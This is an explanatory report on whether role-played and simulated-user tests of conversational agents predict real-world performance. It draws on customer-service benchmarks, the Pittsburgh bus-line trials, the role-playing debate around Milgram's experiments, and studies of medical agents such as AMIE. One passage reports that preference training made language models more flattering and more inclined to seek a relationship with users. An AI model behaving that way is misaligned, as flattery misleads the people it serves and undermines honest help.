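# Testing conversational AI agents in short role-played sessions, and whether the results hold in real use

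## What a role-played test of a conversational agent is

A conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. Airlines and shops use such agents for customer service, and developers are building others to take medical histories, give emotional support or guide group discussions. Researchers and companies often test agents in role-played sessions, in which the experimenter assigns the user's identity, situation or goal. For example, someone with no flight to change plays a passenger who wants to change one, and the experimenter records how well the agent handles the request. The results are then treated as evidence of how the agent would perform with real passengers. This inference depends on several assumptions, any of which can be wrong.

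### One session from start to finish

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 495 role-played conversations from 451 people for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a standard set of test tasks for customer-service agents in air travel and online retail. The players were adults living in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies.

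The participant opens a web page with a chat window and a panel of instructions. The panel contains role-playing rules and a scenario, which gives the user's situation and goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Many tests also include a persona, which gives details of the person to play, such as age, background, views and manner. The participant types one message at a time, and the agent searches and edits a mock database. When the task seems finished, the participant enters a stop command, then fills in a questionnaire about whether the agent completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. A program also compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left, and records a pass or a fail.

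Zhou and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each participant played the part and answered the questionnaire, and they kept only the conversations that passed. This filtering is sensible in an experiment, but in real use a shop also has to deal with customers who go off topic.

Sessions vary in length. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave each participant four retail tasks and expected the four to take 35 to 40 minutes in total, about nine or ten minutes per task. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a study of how the pacing of an agent's replies affects people, 50 participants read short stories that set up a role, then talked to the agent about a career problem and a relationship problem for at least ten minutes each.

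The form of the briefing affects what participants type. A participant who can see the whole scenario may put all of it into the opening message, which real customers rarely do. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), the screen instead reveals the facts gradually during the chat, alongside cards with suggestions that the participant may follow or ignore. This probably makes the opening messages more natural, but a language model writes the cards during the chat, so the model influences what the participant says.

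### Who plays the user

Customer-service studies mostly recruit members of the public. Medical studies more often use trained actors, because medical schools already employ them as "standardized patients" who portray a clinical case for students to practise on. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's diagnostic agent AMIE with 20 actors and 149 scenario packs, each with a known diagnosis. For each case, the same actor held two text chats, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each chat could last up to 20 minutes. The actor then filled in a questionnaire, and a specialist physician scored both consultations against the pack.

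Some roles take more skill to play. For *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), 15 professional actors had to show physical signs on camera, so they studied their packs beforehand and rehearsed in a 20-scenario pilot. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients. The script required them to withhold certain facts until they judged that the agent's questions warranted an answer, a judgment that takes clinical training. Real patients, however, may stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the question.

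The player can also be a simulated user, which is a language model prompted or trained to play the part. Benchmarks such as τ-bench use one by default. The experimenter puts the scenario, and sometimes a persona, into the model's instructions. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes a check in which judges try to identify the persona from the simulated user's messages alone, but notes that a recognisable, consistent persona may still match hardly anyone in the real population.

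In a different kind of study, participants speak for themselves in a conversation that the researcher has staged. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four language models side by side. The prompts were broad: anything at all, something that reflected their values, something controversial where they lived, and their own emotional wellbeing. Participants talked for at least two minutes on each topic, then ranked and rated the models. The experiment took 52 minutes on average. Nobody told participants who to be or what to think, so this was not role play. Many studies of AI facilitators, agents that guide a group discussion without being a party to it, have the same form.

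Such participants are still not real users, meaning people who come to the agent with a need of their own and bear the consequences. Someone in a staged chat brings real opinions, but the researcher chose the occasion and paid for their time.

### Why researchers use role play

The most obvious reason to use role play is safety. If an untested agent misses a heart attack in an actor's story, no one is harmed, because the actor isn't ill. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, regard tests on actual users as the most reliable kind, but say their main drawback is the risk of bad experiences and disrupted service. In psychiatry or emergency medicine, the risk is large enough that role play may be the only acceptable way to begin testing.

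Role play also lets testers give every system the same case. Real patients differ, so an agent that happens to see easier ones will look better. In the AMIE study, the same actor played the same invented patient for both the physician and the agent, which makes a difference in their scores much harder to attribute to chance differences between patients. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) gives this repeatability, along with patient safety, as the reason standardized patients remain central to teaching clinical communication.

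The experimenter also knows the right answer, because they wrote it. Each scenario pack includes the diagnosis, and each τ-bench task includes the correct final database. A real patient's true diagnosis may take months to emerge, or never do so.

A simulated user costs almost nothing to run, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a developer can repeat a test thousands of times. People cost more, though not always a great deal. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for 52 minutes each, or roughly £5,500 in total wages. Preparation is often the larger expense. In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) stress how much care goes into instructing participants and designing tasks that resemble real conditions. They also warn that a controlled laboratory is not necessarily comparable to the real world.

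### External validity and transfer

External validity, a term from social science, is the degree to which a study's finding holds for people, settings, versions of the agent and outcomes other than those studied. This definition is adapted from one by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes their version, which refers to variation in "persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". The agent is the treatment here, and companies update their agents often, so the version on sale may not be the version in the study. *External Validity* (2015) quotes a stricter standard from the economist Charles Manski, which few role-played sessions could meet. It requires the outcomes in the experiment to have the same distribution as the outcomes in the actual programme.

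External validity in general is hard to establish because there is no limit to the settings where a finding might be applied. *Switching Contexts* (2021), a paper on language software, adopts a useful distinction between a study's potential to transfer somewhere and its actual transfer to a particular decision at another time and place. In this narrower sense, a laboratory finding transfers if it holds in the target setting, meaning the users, community, period and conditions in which someone intends to deploy the agent.

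A finding can transfer in size, in direction or in the ranking of systems. Suppose a company compares two agents with its current service and measures how much each agent changes the share of customers whose problem gets solved. The numbers below are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | +10 points | +5 points | |
| Field, case 1 | +3 | +1 | direction and ranking |
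| Field, case 2 | +3 | +6 | direction only |
| Field, case 3 | −4 | −8 | ranking only |

In case 3, which is the easiest to overlook, the laboratory test correctly identified the better agent, but the company would have done best to install neither. A buyer who has already decided to install one of the two needs only the ranking. A regulator asking whether an agent does more good than harm needs the direction of its effect, and anyone weighing the benefit against the price needs the size of that benefit.

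The direction of a measured effect is often more reliable than its size. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports how much better AI agents perform when a human takes part in the work, using a language model to simulate the human. When the researchers tried other models as the simulator on a subset of 60 tasks, the gain stayed positive with all of them, but its size changed.

The evidence on rankings is mixed. When Kirk and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play each of their participants, the simulated group ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the people had, though it predicted individual choices poorly. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites several evaluations in which changing the simulator reordered the models. These findings can both be true, because some of Kirk's four models were clearly better liked than others, and it takes a much smaller disturbance to reorder models that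 are nearly equal.

### From the session to deployment

Anyone who uses a simulated session to predict how an agent will do in service is making a chain of inferences.

The agent that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the user and in as many as 77.8% of the same tasks when the user was simulated.

A participant playing a customer reads the order number off the briefing sheet and gets paid whether or not the refund arrives, whereas a real customer has to find the order number and loses money if the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need. Measuring the difference requires a live service, such as the Pittsburgh bus-information line, where organisers once passed evening calls to competing systems.

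Kirk and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences made the models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short test, but a 52-minute experiment cannot show whether they still want them after six months.

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with only the first group would have overestimated the agent's completion rate for the second.

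τ-bench's automatic check and the participants in Zhou's study often disagreed. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is clearly right, since a customer may leave happy without noticing that the agent booked the wrong date. The airline and the passenger care whether the passenger ends up on the right plane, and neither the check nor the participants' ratings measure that.

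Some tests need only part of the chain of inferences from simulated users to real use. A test with human players doesn't require inferring how people would behave from how simulated users behave. If the participants speak for themselves, they don't have to play an assigned role either, though the session is still staged.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and repairing one does nothing for the next. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* is a good example. It presents a method for making simulated users behave more like humans, and for customer service its model of human behaviour was the set of 495 conversations from Zhou and colleagues. The customers in those conversations were recruited participants playing a part. A simulator that matched them perfectly would close the gap between simulated users and role-playing people, and would reproduce whatever separates role-playing people from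 real customers. (For coding and general chat the same project used conversations with actual users, which avoids the problem.)

If one could measure the same success rate at every stage, the total error would be the sum of the errors at each link:

$$R_{\text{deployment}} - R_{\text{session}} = d_{\text{simulation}} + d_{\text{role}} + d_{\text{time}} + d_{\text{population}} + d_{\text{outcome}}$$

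Each term can be positive or negative. If three links each overstate the agent's performance by five points, the forecast will be 15 points too high. If one link overstates it by ten points and another understates it by ten, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

Errors can cancel within a single link too. Seshadri and colleagues sorted their tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user. On the hardest tasks it never succeeded in simulation, but with American participants it managed 30.8%. On moderately hard tasks it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% with participants. The simulator was too pessimistic by about 31 points in one place and too optimistic by 21 in the other, yet an average over the two groups, weighted equally, would be off by only about five. (Some of the 31 points probably comes from the sorting. Tasks picked because all five simulated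 runs failed would tend to do better on any rerun, even with the same simulator.)

A close match between laboratory and field figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because it may depend on a particular mix of easy and hard tasks or on a particular group of users. The match can disappear when the agent moves to a setting where either is different.

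## How people given a task differ from people who have one

Assigning someone a goal changes both why and how they talk to an agent. A participant recruited to test a telephone line for bus times has a sheet showing a stop, a destination and an arrival time, and wants to finish the exercise. A real user needs to get somewhere, may already be at the stop, and may hang up if the bus arrives during the call.

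The two groups also differ in what they know. Local people often know their route and only want the time, so they ask for the bus by number. A participant who has never been to the city has only the task sheet to go on and tends to borrow its words. Careful experimenters avoid supplying the vocabulary by drawing maps and clocks instead of writing sentences, but the sheet still determines which facts the caller has. Participants are also more likely to call from a quiet room on a good line. The sheet's writer knew what the agent could do, so the sheet seldom contains a request that the agent can't handle.

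Researchers measured many of these differences on telephone agents between 1996 and 2010. Speech recognition was poor then, so the success rates are a weak guide to how current agents perform. The comparisons are still useful because some of them tested the same agent with callers who were given a task and callers who had their own.

### The Pittsburgh bus line

Let's Go was an automated telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh, built at Carnegie Mellon University. The transport authority sent callers to it at night and at weekends, when no staff were on duty. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) used the service to examine how closely a standard laboratory test resembles ordinary use.

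Ai and colleagues first read 15 earlier studies to learn how such experiments were usually run. Most experimenters had recruited students or colleagues, brought them to a quiet room, set them fixed tasks in a fixed order and paid them whether or not they succeeded. Only one team had used a market research company to find likely users. The researchers followed the majority and recruited 39 native speakers of American English from the University of Pittsburgh. Each participant rang Let's Go from a landline in the laboratory and asked about three journeys, which produced 102 usable dialogues in total. For comparison, the researchers took 200 calls that the public made to the same version of the agent over four days.

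The estimated completion rate was 80.7% for the recruits and 67% for the public. By a rough calculation from the number of calls, the gap is 2.7 standard errors, but this treats the calls as independent even though most recruits made several. The recruits did better even though one of their three journeys needed a change of bus, which Let's Go had no explicit way of handling.

These rates are automatic estimates. A program counted a call as complete if the agent collected enough information to search the timetable and then read out a result. If the agent misheard the destination and gave times for the wrong bus, the call still counted.

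Recruits said more in each turn and took more turns. Ai and colleagues took these longer laboratory calls as a sign that recruits were more patient and tried harder. Members of the public interrupted the agent more, pressed the telephone keys more and asked for help more often. They also spoke more slowly, which the researchers thought might come from calling in the street or worrying about missing a bus. The callers' surroundings did differ. When the researchers transcribed the callers' first turns by hand, 20% of those from the public contained only background noise, compared with 2% of those from recruits.

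Let's Go opened each call by asking what it could do for the caller. Most members of the public answered with a route number, while recruits often began with a place, partly because their tasks specified places. This also means the tasks left out a common reason for calling, which was to get the time of a bus the caller already knew.

Callers in both groups, however, spent a similar share of their turns supplying information, and the agent asked for details and confirmed them about equally often. The speech recogniser also rejected about as many turns from each group, with similar confidence scores. Ai and colleagues declined to conclude that the recogniser handled both groups' speech equally well, because the only evidence was its own log.

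They concluded from the results that laboratory calls may be good enough for building a simulated user that works at the level of "names a place" or "answers yes", but not one that has to reproduce interruptions or choice of words. They also suggested keeping help messages for the public short, since the callers who asked for help more often also interrupted more.

### A ranking that reversed

*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a competition on the same bus line. Four teams entered agents for a control test. Callers saw eight scenarios on a web page, mostly as pictures, and rang each agent twice. They were mainly dialogue researchers from around the world, and most didn't know Pittsburgh. The organisers dropped one agent because it had connection faults and a low completion rate. The other three then took calls from the public in July and August 2010,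 alternating every two days.

The organisers checked the logs by hand and counted a call as a success if the agent gave the right schedule or correctly said there was no bus, with some leeway over times and stops. The table shows the completion rates, with standard errors in brackets, and the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes the recogniser made divided by the number of words the caller spoke.

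| | Completion, control | Completion, live | Word error rate, control | Word error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| System 3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| System 4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 led System 4 by 14.8 points in the control test and trailed it by 7.3 points in the live one. To see whether chance could explain this, one can combine the published standard errors:

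$$\text{control: } \sqrt{3.6^2 + 4.8^2} = 6.0 \qquad \text{live: } \sqrt{2.3^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.9$$

Each gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors from zero, one positive and one negative. They differ by 22.1 points, or 3.3 standard errors. The calls weren't fully independent, since each control caller rang every system twice, but only strong dependence could explain a difference that large.

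Only System 3 clearly got worse. Its completion rate fell by 24.8 points, nearly six standard errors, while the rates for Systems 1 and 4 each fell by less than one standard error. A developer who knew that field results tend to be lower, and subtracted the average fall of 10.7 points from every control score, would still have ranked System 3 first by almost 15 points.

Speech recognition seems to account for much of the reversal. Systems 3 and 4 had nearly the same word error rate with the researchers, but with the public it rose by 14.6 points for System 3 and by 8.2 for System 4. Black and colleagues think conversation design contributed. System 4 asked for one item at a time, which probably drew short, predictable answers from anyone. System 3 left callers more freedom, and dialogue researchers may know how to talk to a machine without being led. System 3 also confirmed callers' words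 less often than the other systems did. This kept its calls short, at 80 seconds on average in live use, but probably let more mistakes through once recognition got worse. No experiment was run to separate these causes.

The published breakdown also lets readers work out how the calls failed. In the control test, System 3 never wrongly told a caller that there was no bus or that it didn't cover the route. In live use, it did so in about 18 calls out of 100. Calls that ended with no information at all rose from about 1 in 100 to 14, but wrong schedules fell from about 9 in 100 to between 3 and 4. System 4 also gave more false "no bus" answers and fewer wrong schedules in live use. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its completion rate stayed steady even though its errors changed considerably.

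The reason the public received fewer wrong schedules is unclear. Perhaps people who know the city notice a misheard stop and object, while a control caller reading an unfamiliar street name off a picture might not. Scoring may also matter, because the scorer of a live call has no assigned task to compare with the answer and has to infer from the call what the caller wanted.

The order of Systems 3 and 4 still reverses when all calls without information are left out. System 3 then has the higher completion rate in the control test (90.6% against 82.5%), and System 4 has the higher rate in live use (80.8% against 75.1%). These calls were a concern because connection problems could have caused the reversal. The organisers suspected that some live calls never reached System 3, and they counted every call without information as a failure, even if the caller had hung up because the bus came.

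The Challenge doesn't show how much of System 3's fall came from the assigned goals, because the control callers also differed from the public in profession, local knowledge and telephone line. Ai's recruits were much closer to ordinary callers, but they too were students or staff in a quiet room.

### Callers who don't cooperate

An Italian trial came closer to separating the effect of an assigned goal from differences between people. In *Dialogos*, Albesano, Baggia and colleagues describe a 1996 telephone agent for railway timetables, which they tested on 493 people recruited from across the country. They asked each person to make three calls, mostly from home but some from phone boxes, cars and stations. The researchers assigned the departure and arrival cities for the first call and let callers choose their own for the third.

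Failures that the researchers blamed on the caller fell from 19.1% of first calls to 12.0% of third calls, presumably because people were learning how to use the agent. Failures blamed on the agent rose from 12.5% to 16.8%, partly because callers asked about cities that weren't in the database, which can't happen when an experimenter picks the cities from it. Practice and free choice changed together, so the trial can't cleanly separate their effects. Even on the third call, callers didn't necessarily need to take a train.

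Of the 1,363 calls, 71.7% succeeded. When Albesano and colleagues left out calls that failed because of uncooperative callers, the rate was 84.5%, and they concluded that a realistic evaluation needs real users. The gap shows how much a test's results can improve from screening out awkward participants, as Zhou and colleagues did with their role-played customer-service conversations. But all 493 callers were recruits, so the gap doesn't compare recruits with the public. Some of the callers labelled uncooperative were also probably inexperienced rather than unwilling, since the researchers suspected that callers were learning to wait for the tone before speaking.

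Whether recruits cooperate too much or too little depends on what one means by cooperation. Ai's recruits were patient and kept going. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, complain of nearly the opposite. They argue that online workers want to finish many tasks quickly, so they accept wrong answers and drop the assigned goal if pursuing it would take longer. Their example is a paid user who asks for an Eritrean restaurant. The agent asks whether they want any kind of food, and the user says yes. (The real user they set beside this, who objects and explains what Eritrean food is like, is their own invention.)

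The two accounts are compatible. Ai's recruits had three calls to make in a laboratory and nothing to gain from rushing, whereas online workers paid by the task earn more by finishing sooner. Both groups are trying to complete the exercise, and neither needs the answer. A test can therefore overstate an agent's success because participants put up with a long conversation, or because they accept a result that a real user would reject.

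### Recruited participants in 2025 and 2026

Typed conversations with language models don't involve speech recognition, so System 3's problem with misheard street names doesn't affect them. But the differences in motive and knowledge don't depend on speech, and researchers still rely on assigned tasks. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of how people's expectations limit their use of chat-based search, recruited 450 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned each of them one of six decision-making tasks. It particularly encouraged people who had never used ChatGPT or anything like it to take part. That makes sense for studying expectations, but such a group may be a poor guide to the regular users of an existing product.

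A newer problem is that paid participants may have a language model write for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 respondents on each. Its checks flagged 8% of the Prolific respondents and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk respondents as using a language model. Because these were survey answers, the figures don't show that participants in agent tests do the same. But someone willing to let a language model answer a survey has the same reason to let it take part in a role-played chat, and the experimenter would then be testing the agent against a simulated user without intending to.

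Using records of real conversations instead of recruits introduces other distortions. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which studies people who ask language models subjective personal questions, lists the weaknesses of each of its several kinds of data. The people who donated their chat histories had all had at least 50 conversations and were willing to install or use the researchers' tool. WildChat, a public collection of chats, contains too many heavy users and no demographic information. The people in these datasets had needs of their own, but they may still differ from the users in a given target setting. The cleanest modern comparison would repeat Ai's design, with recruits and ordinary users using the same version of an agent over the same few days.

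### The dispute over role playing in psychology

Social psychologists argued for a long time about whether role playing could replace real situations in experiments. The argument began over ethics, because many of their experiments relied on deceiving participants. Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, suggested role playing as a promising alternative, in which researchers tell participants what is going on and ask them to act as if the situation were real. Freedman (1969) replied that this would mostly return psychology to a time before it was a science, when people relied on hunches and shared opinion instead of evidence. The worry was that participants would report what they think they would do, and people are often wrong about that.

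Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments became the main test case. Participants believed they were giving another person stronger and stronger electric shocks on an experimenter's orders, and in one version 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Yale students and psychiatrists who heard the set-up failed to predict the result. *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience* (Geller, 1975) describes how another psychologist, Mixon, read people partial accounts of the experiment and asked how it would end. The predicted rate of full obedience ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the wording.

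Defenders of role playing replied that this was the wrong kind of role playing, because predicting what happens in a story is different from acting it out. Freedman knew of no study in which participants had gone through a fully staged experiment knowing it was staged. When Mixon had ten men act the scene, using a paper drawing as the shock generator, six went to the end.

Geller, whose dissertation committee Milgram chaired, ran three versions of the experiment with the original equipment. In one, the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone. In another, the victim had made release on request a condition of taking part. All the role players were told the shocks were fake. Two judges watched video and rated how involved each man was, based on his voice, his posture and how seriously he took the procedure. The table gives the percentage who obeyed to the end.

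| | Baseline | Orders by telephone | Conditional consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's deceived participants | 65 | 23 | 40 |
| All role players | 52 | 33 | 50 |
| Most involved third | 50 | 22 | 40 |
| Middle third | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| Least involved third | 70 | 56 | 70 |

None of the differences between Milgram's deceived participants and the role players as a whole was statistically significant, but a test with 30 or 40 men in a group can easily miss a real difference. Moving the experimenter out of the room reduced obedience in both groups, but the drop among the role players was less than half as large, about 18 percentage points compared with 42.5 among Milgram's participants.

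The most involved men look much like Milgram's, but each third contains only about ten people, and the 22% is two men out of nine. The middle third doesn't fit a steady trend. Judges who watched a whole session knew who had obeyed when they rated involvement, although their ratings of the first three minutes, before anyone could have known, pointed the same way. The men's own reports of how involved they felt did not predict obedience.

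The least involved men may be more relevant to testing agents. Most of them obeyed in every version, probably because going along is the easiest thing to do when nothing is at stake. The paid user who settled for any kind of food did much the same.

The choice of measure matters as well. Geller's review includes a study by Holmes and Bennett, in which role players could reproduce the anxiety that people report but not the bodily changes that go with it. In another, by Willis and Willis, role players reproduced an obvious effect, conforming more to people who seemed competent, and missed a subtler one. (A later study did find the subtler effect, so this isn't a firm limit.)

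Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, argues that involvement is not enough. People can tremble or lose their temper in a role for reasons unrelated to the theory under test. Mixon's six men who kept pressing an imaginary lever may have been obeying authority, or they may have been doing what an actor is supposed to do. Movahedi thinks that role playing is justified when it creates the conditions the research question is about, and that no general verdict on the method is possible.

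Participants in a role-played session really do hold a conversation with the agent, so Freedman's objection has little force against a record of whether the agent understood a request or changed the right booking. It has much more force against a questionnaire item such as whether the participant would use the agent again, because someone who never had a flight to change can only guess. Eskenazi and colleagues measured this more directly on DialPort, a website that connects visitors to several research agents, by counting how many of the crowd workers they had paid to try it came back later without pay.

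## From acted symptoms to real patients

Medical agents are a good example of how results change as a test gets closer to real use. Researchers have tested them on exam questions, on complete written cases, with simulated patients, with members of the public playing patients, with trained actors and, more recently, with real patients. One research team ran the first four of these on the same medical conditions, so readers can see at which stage high scores drop.

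### Ten cases and 1,298 participants

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, or disposition: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

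In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The text also describes his degree course and medical history, so that participants would have to pick out the relevant facts.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Their list of conditions was marked correct if at least one matched the answer key.

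Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios with no human involved, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Test | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participant using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a language model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate the problem's urgency. Even so, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

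Bean and colleagues took the exam questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and picked the 236 that mentioned conditions from their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores had little relation to how participants did with the same model and condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the participants using it answered correctly. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and each moved the score by 17 points. But noise can't explain why the exam score was higher than the participants' score in 56 of 60 comparisons.

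### Where the information was lost

Information could get lost on its way to the model or on its way back. When participants used the models, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of 68.6%. The models had identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole case directly, so about 26 points were lost before the model made a correct suggestion. At least another 34 points were lost between the suggestion and the participant's answer.

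To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to suggest other causes.

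Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, although only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would have asked about it.

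The models made plainer mistakes too. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also the Australian emergency line.

Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring probably exaggerates the loss of correct suggestions, because it didn't penalize wrong answers. A participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been marked correct about 69% of the time.

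### What the simulated patients missed

Simulated patients reproduced roughly half of the fall in naming conditions and none of the fall in choosing a course of action. They could still have been useful if they had shown which scenarios would give people trouble. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line for each model across the ten scenarios:

$$\text{human success} = a + b \times \text{simulated success}$$

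If $b$ is 1, a scenario that is ten points easier for simulated patients is also ten points easier for people, on average. If $b$ is 0, the simulated result does not help predict the human one. The table gives $b$ with its 95% interval.

| Model | Course of action | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

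The intervals are wide because there are only ten scenarios, but none reaches 1. For naming conditions, there is no sign of a relationship.

The figures for course of action make the simulation look slightly worse than it is. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. Human success rates are usually less extreme, so $b$ would probably have been below 1 even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios correctly. The uniformity is still a fault, because people given the same case make different choices. These results come from a single set of instructions given to GPT-4o, and researchers have since studied simulated users in customer service much more closely.

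### Would newer models do better?

All three models date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human participants and 2026 models. The closest study is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which retested consumer health AI on written cases without human participants. As its title indicates, the test's setup affects how often a model appears to misjudge urgency. Better scores on written cases therefore wouldn't be enough to show that users benefit from newer models.

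Bean's results suggest where a stronger model could help. The 2024 models were already close to perfect at naming conditions when they had the whole case, so extra medical knowledge would add little there. Any improvement would have to come from the conversation, for example from asking how quickly the headache started or ending with one clear recommendation. But the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a more capable model could give much better advice. Some of that improvement would probably reach users, but the 2024 data can't show how much.

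### How acting changes the result

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their written scenarios left out the urgency and stress of having frightening symptoms. Role-played tests could make an agent look worse or better than it would with real patients.

It could look worse because participants work from a briefing instead of symptoms they feel. Someone with a real headache knows whether it started suddenly, and if the agent asks whether it hurts more when they bend down, they can try it. A participant has to remember what the briefing said, and must guess if it didn't include the answer. Participants also have no pain to motivate them to continue the conversation. These differences may explain some of the omissions in Bean's transcripts.

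On the other hand, the briefing lists the important symptoms. Doctors chose them, described them in plain language and made sure the right course of action was unambiguous. A real patient has to work out which of several aches is worth mentioning, and may leave out the important one because it seems irrelevant or embarrassing. Bean's scenarios included irrelevant details to make the task more realistic, but they still gave participants all the information they needed.

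The control group worked from the same scenarios, so a handicap that affected everyone equally would cancel out when the groups are compared. Acting could explain why the models' users did worse only if it harms conversations more than web searches. It might, because an agent may ask for facts that aren't in the briefing, and a search engine won't. But most of the omissions that Bean and colleagues describe were of facts that participants had been given.

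### AMIE with trained actors

Trained actors are less likely to forget their symptoms. Google's diagnostic agent, AMIE, also differs from the general-purpose models in Bean's study because its developers optimised it for taking a medical history. In a trial with actors, Tu and colleagues found that AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians. The later journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, covers 159 scenarios. Specialist physicians rated AMIE above the primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

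Tu and colleagues warn that the study doesn't represent usual practice, since most physicians don't normally consult by text chat.

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, actors played patients over three visits. AMIE's treatment plans were at least comparable to the physicians', and the physicians did not outperform it in any area.

### AMIE with real patients

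*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. The researchers released the results as a preprint in March 2026. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Google announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

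The patients had all booked urgent appointments. Up to five days beforehand, each chatted with AMIE by text from their own computer. AMIE asked about the problem and presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinic's physician or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary. The patients' symptoms were real, but the researchers had recruited them to use AMIE and paid them $25, later raised to $50.

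They were also a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the patients with these visits, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 also attended their appointment. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients who had a known pregnancy, a mental health complaint or only a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, whereas about half of the participants were under 50.

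Two people had to leave the study mid-chat because they wanted to discuss a concern other than the recorded reason for their visit, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. An actor's briefing would rarely include such a mismatch.

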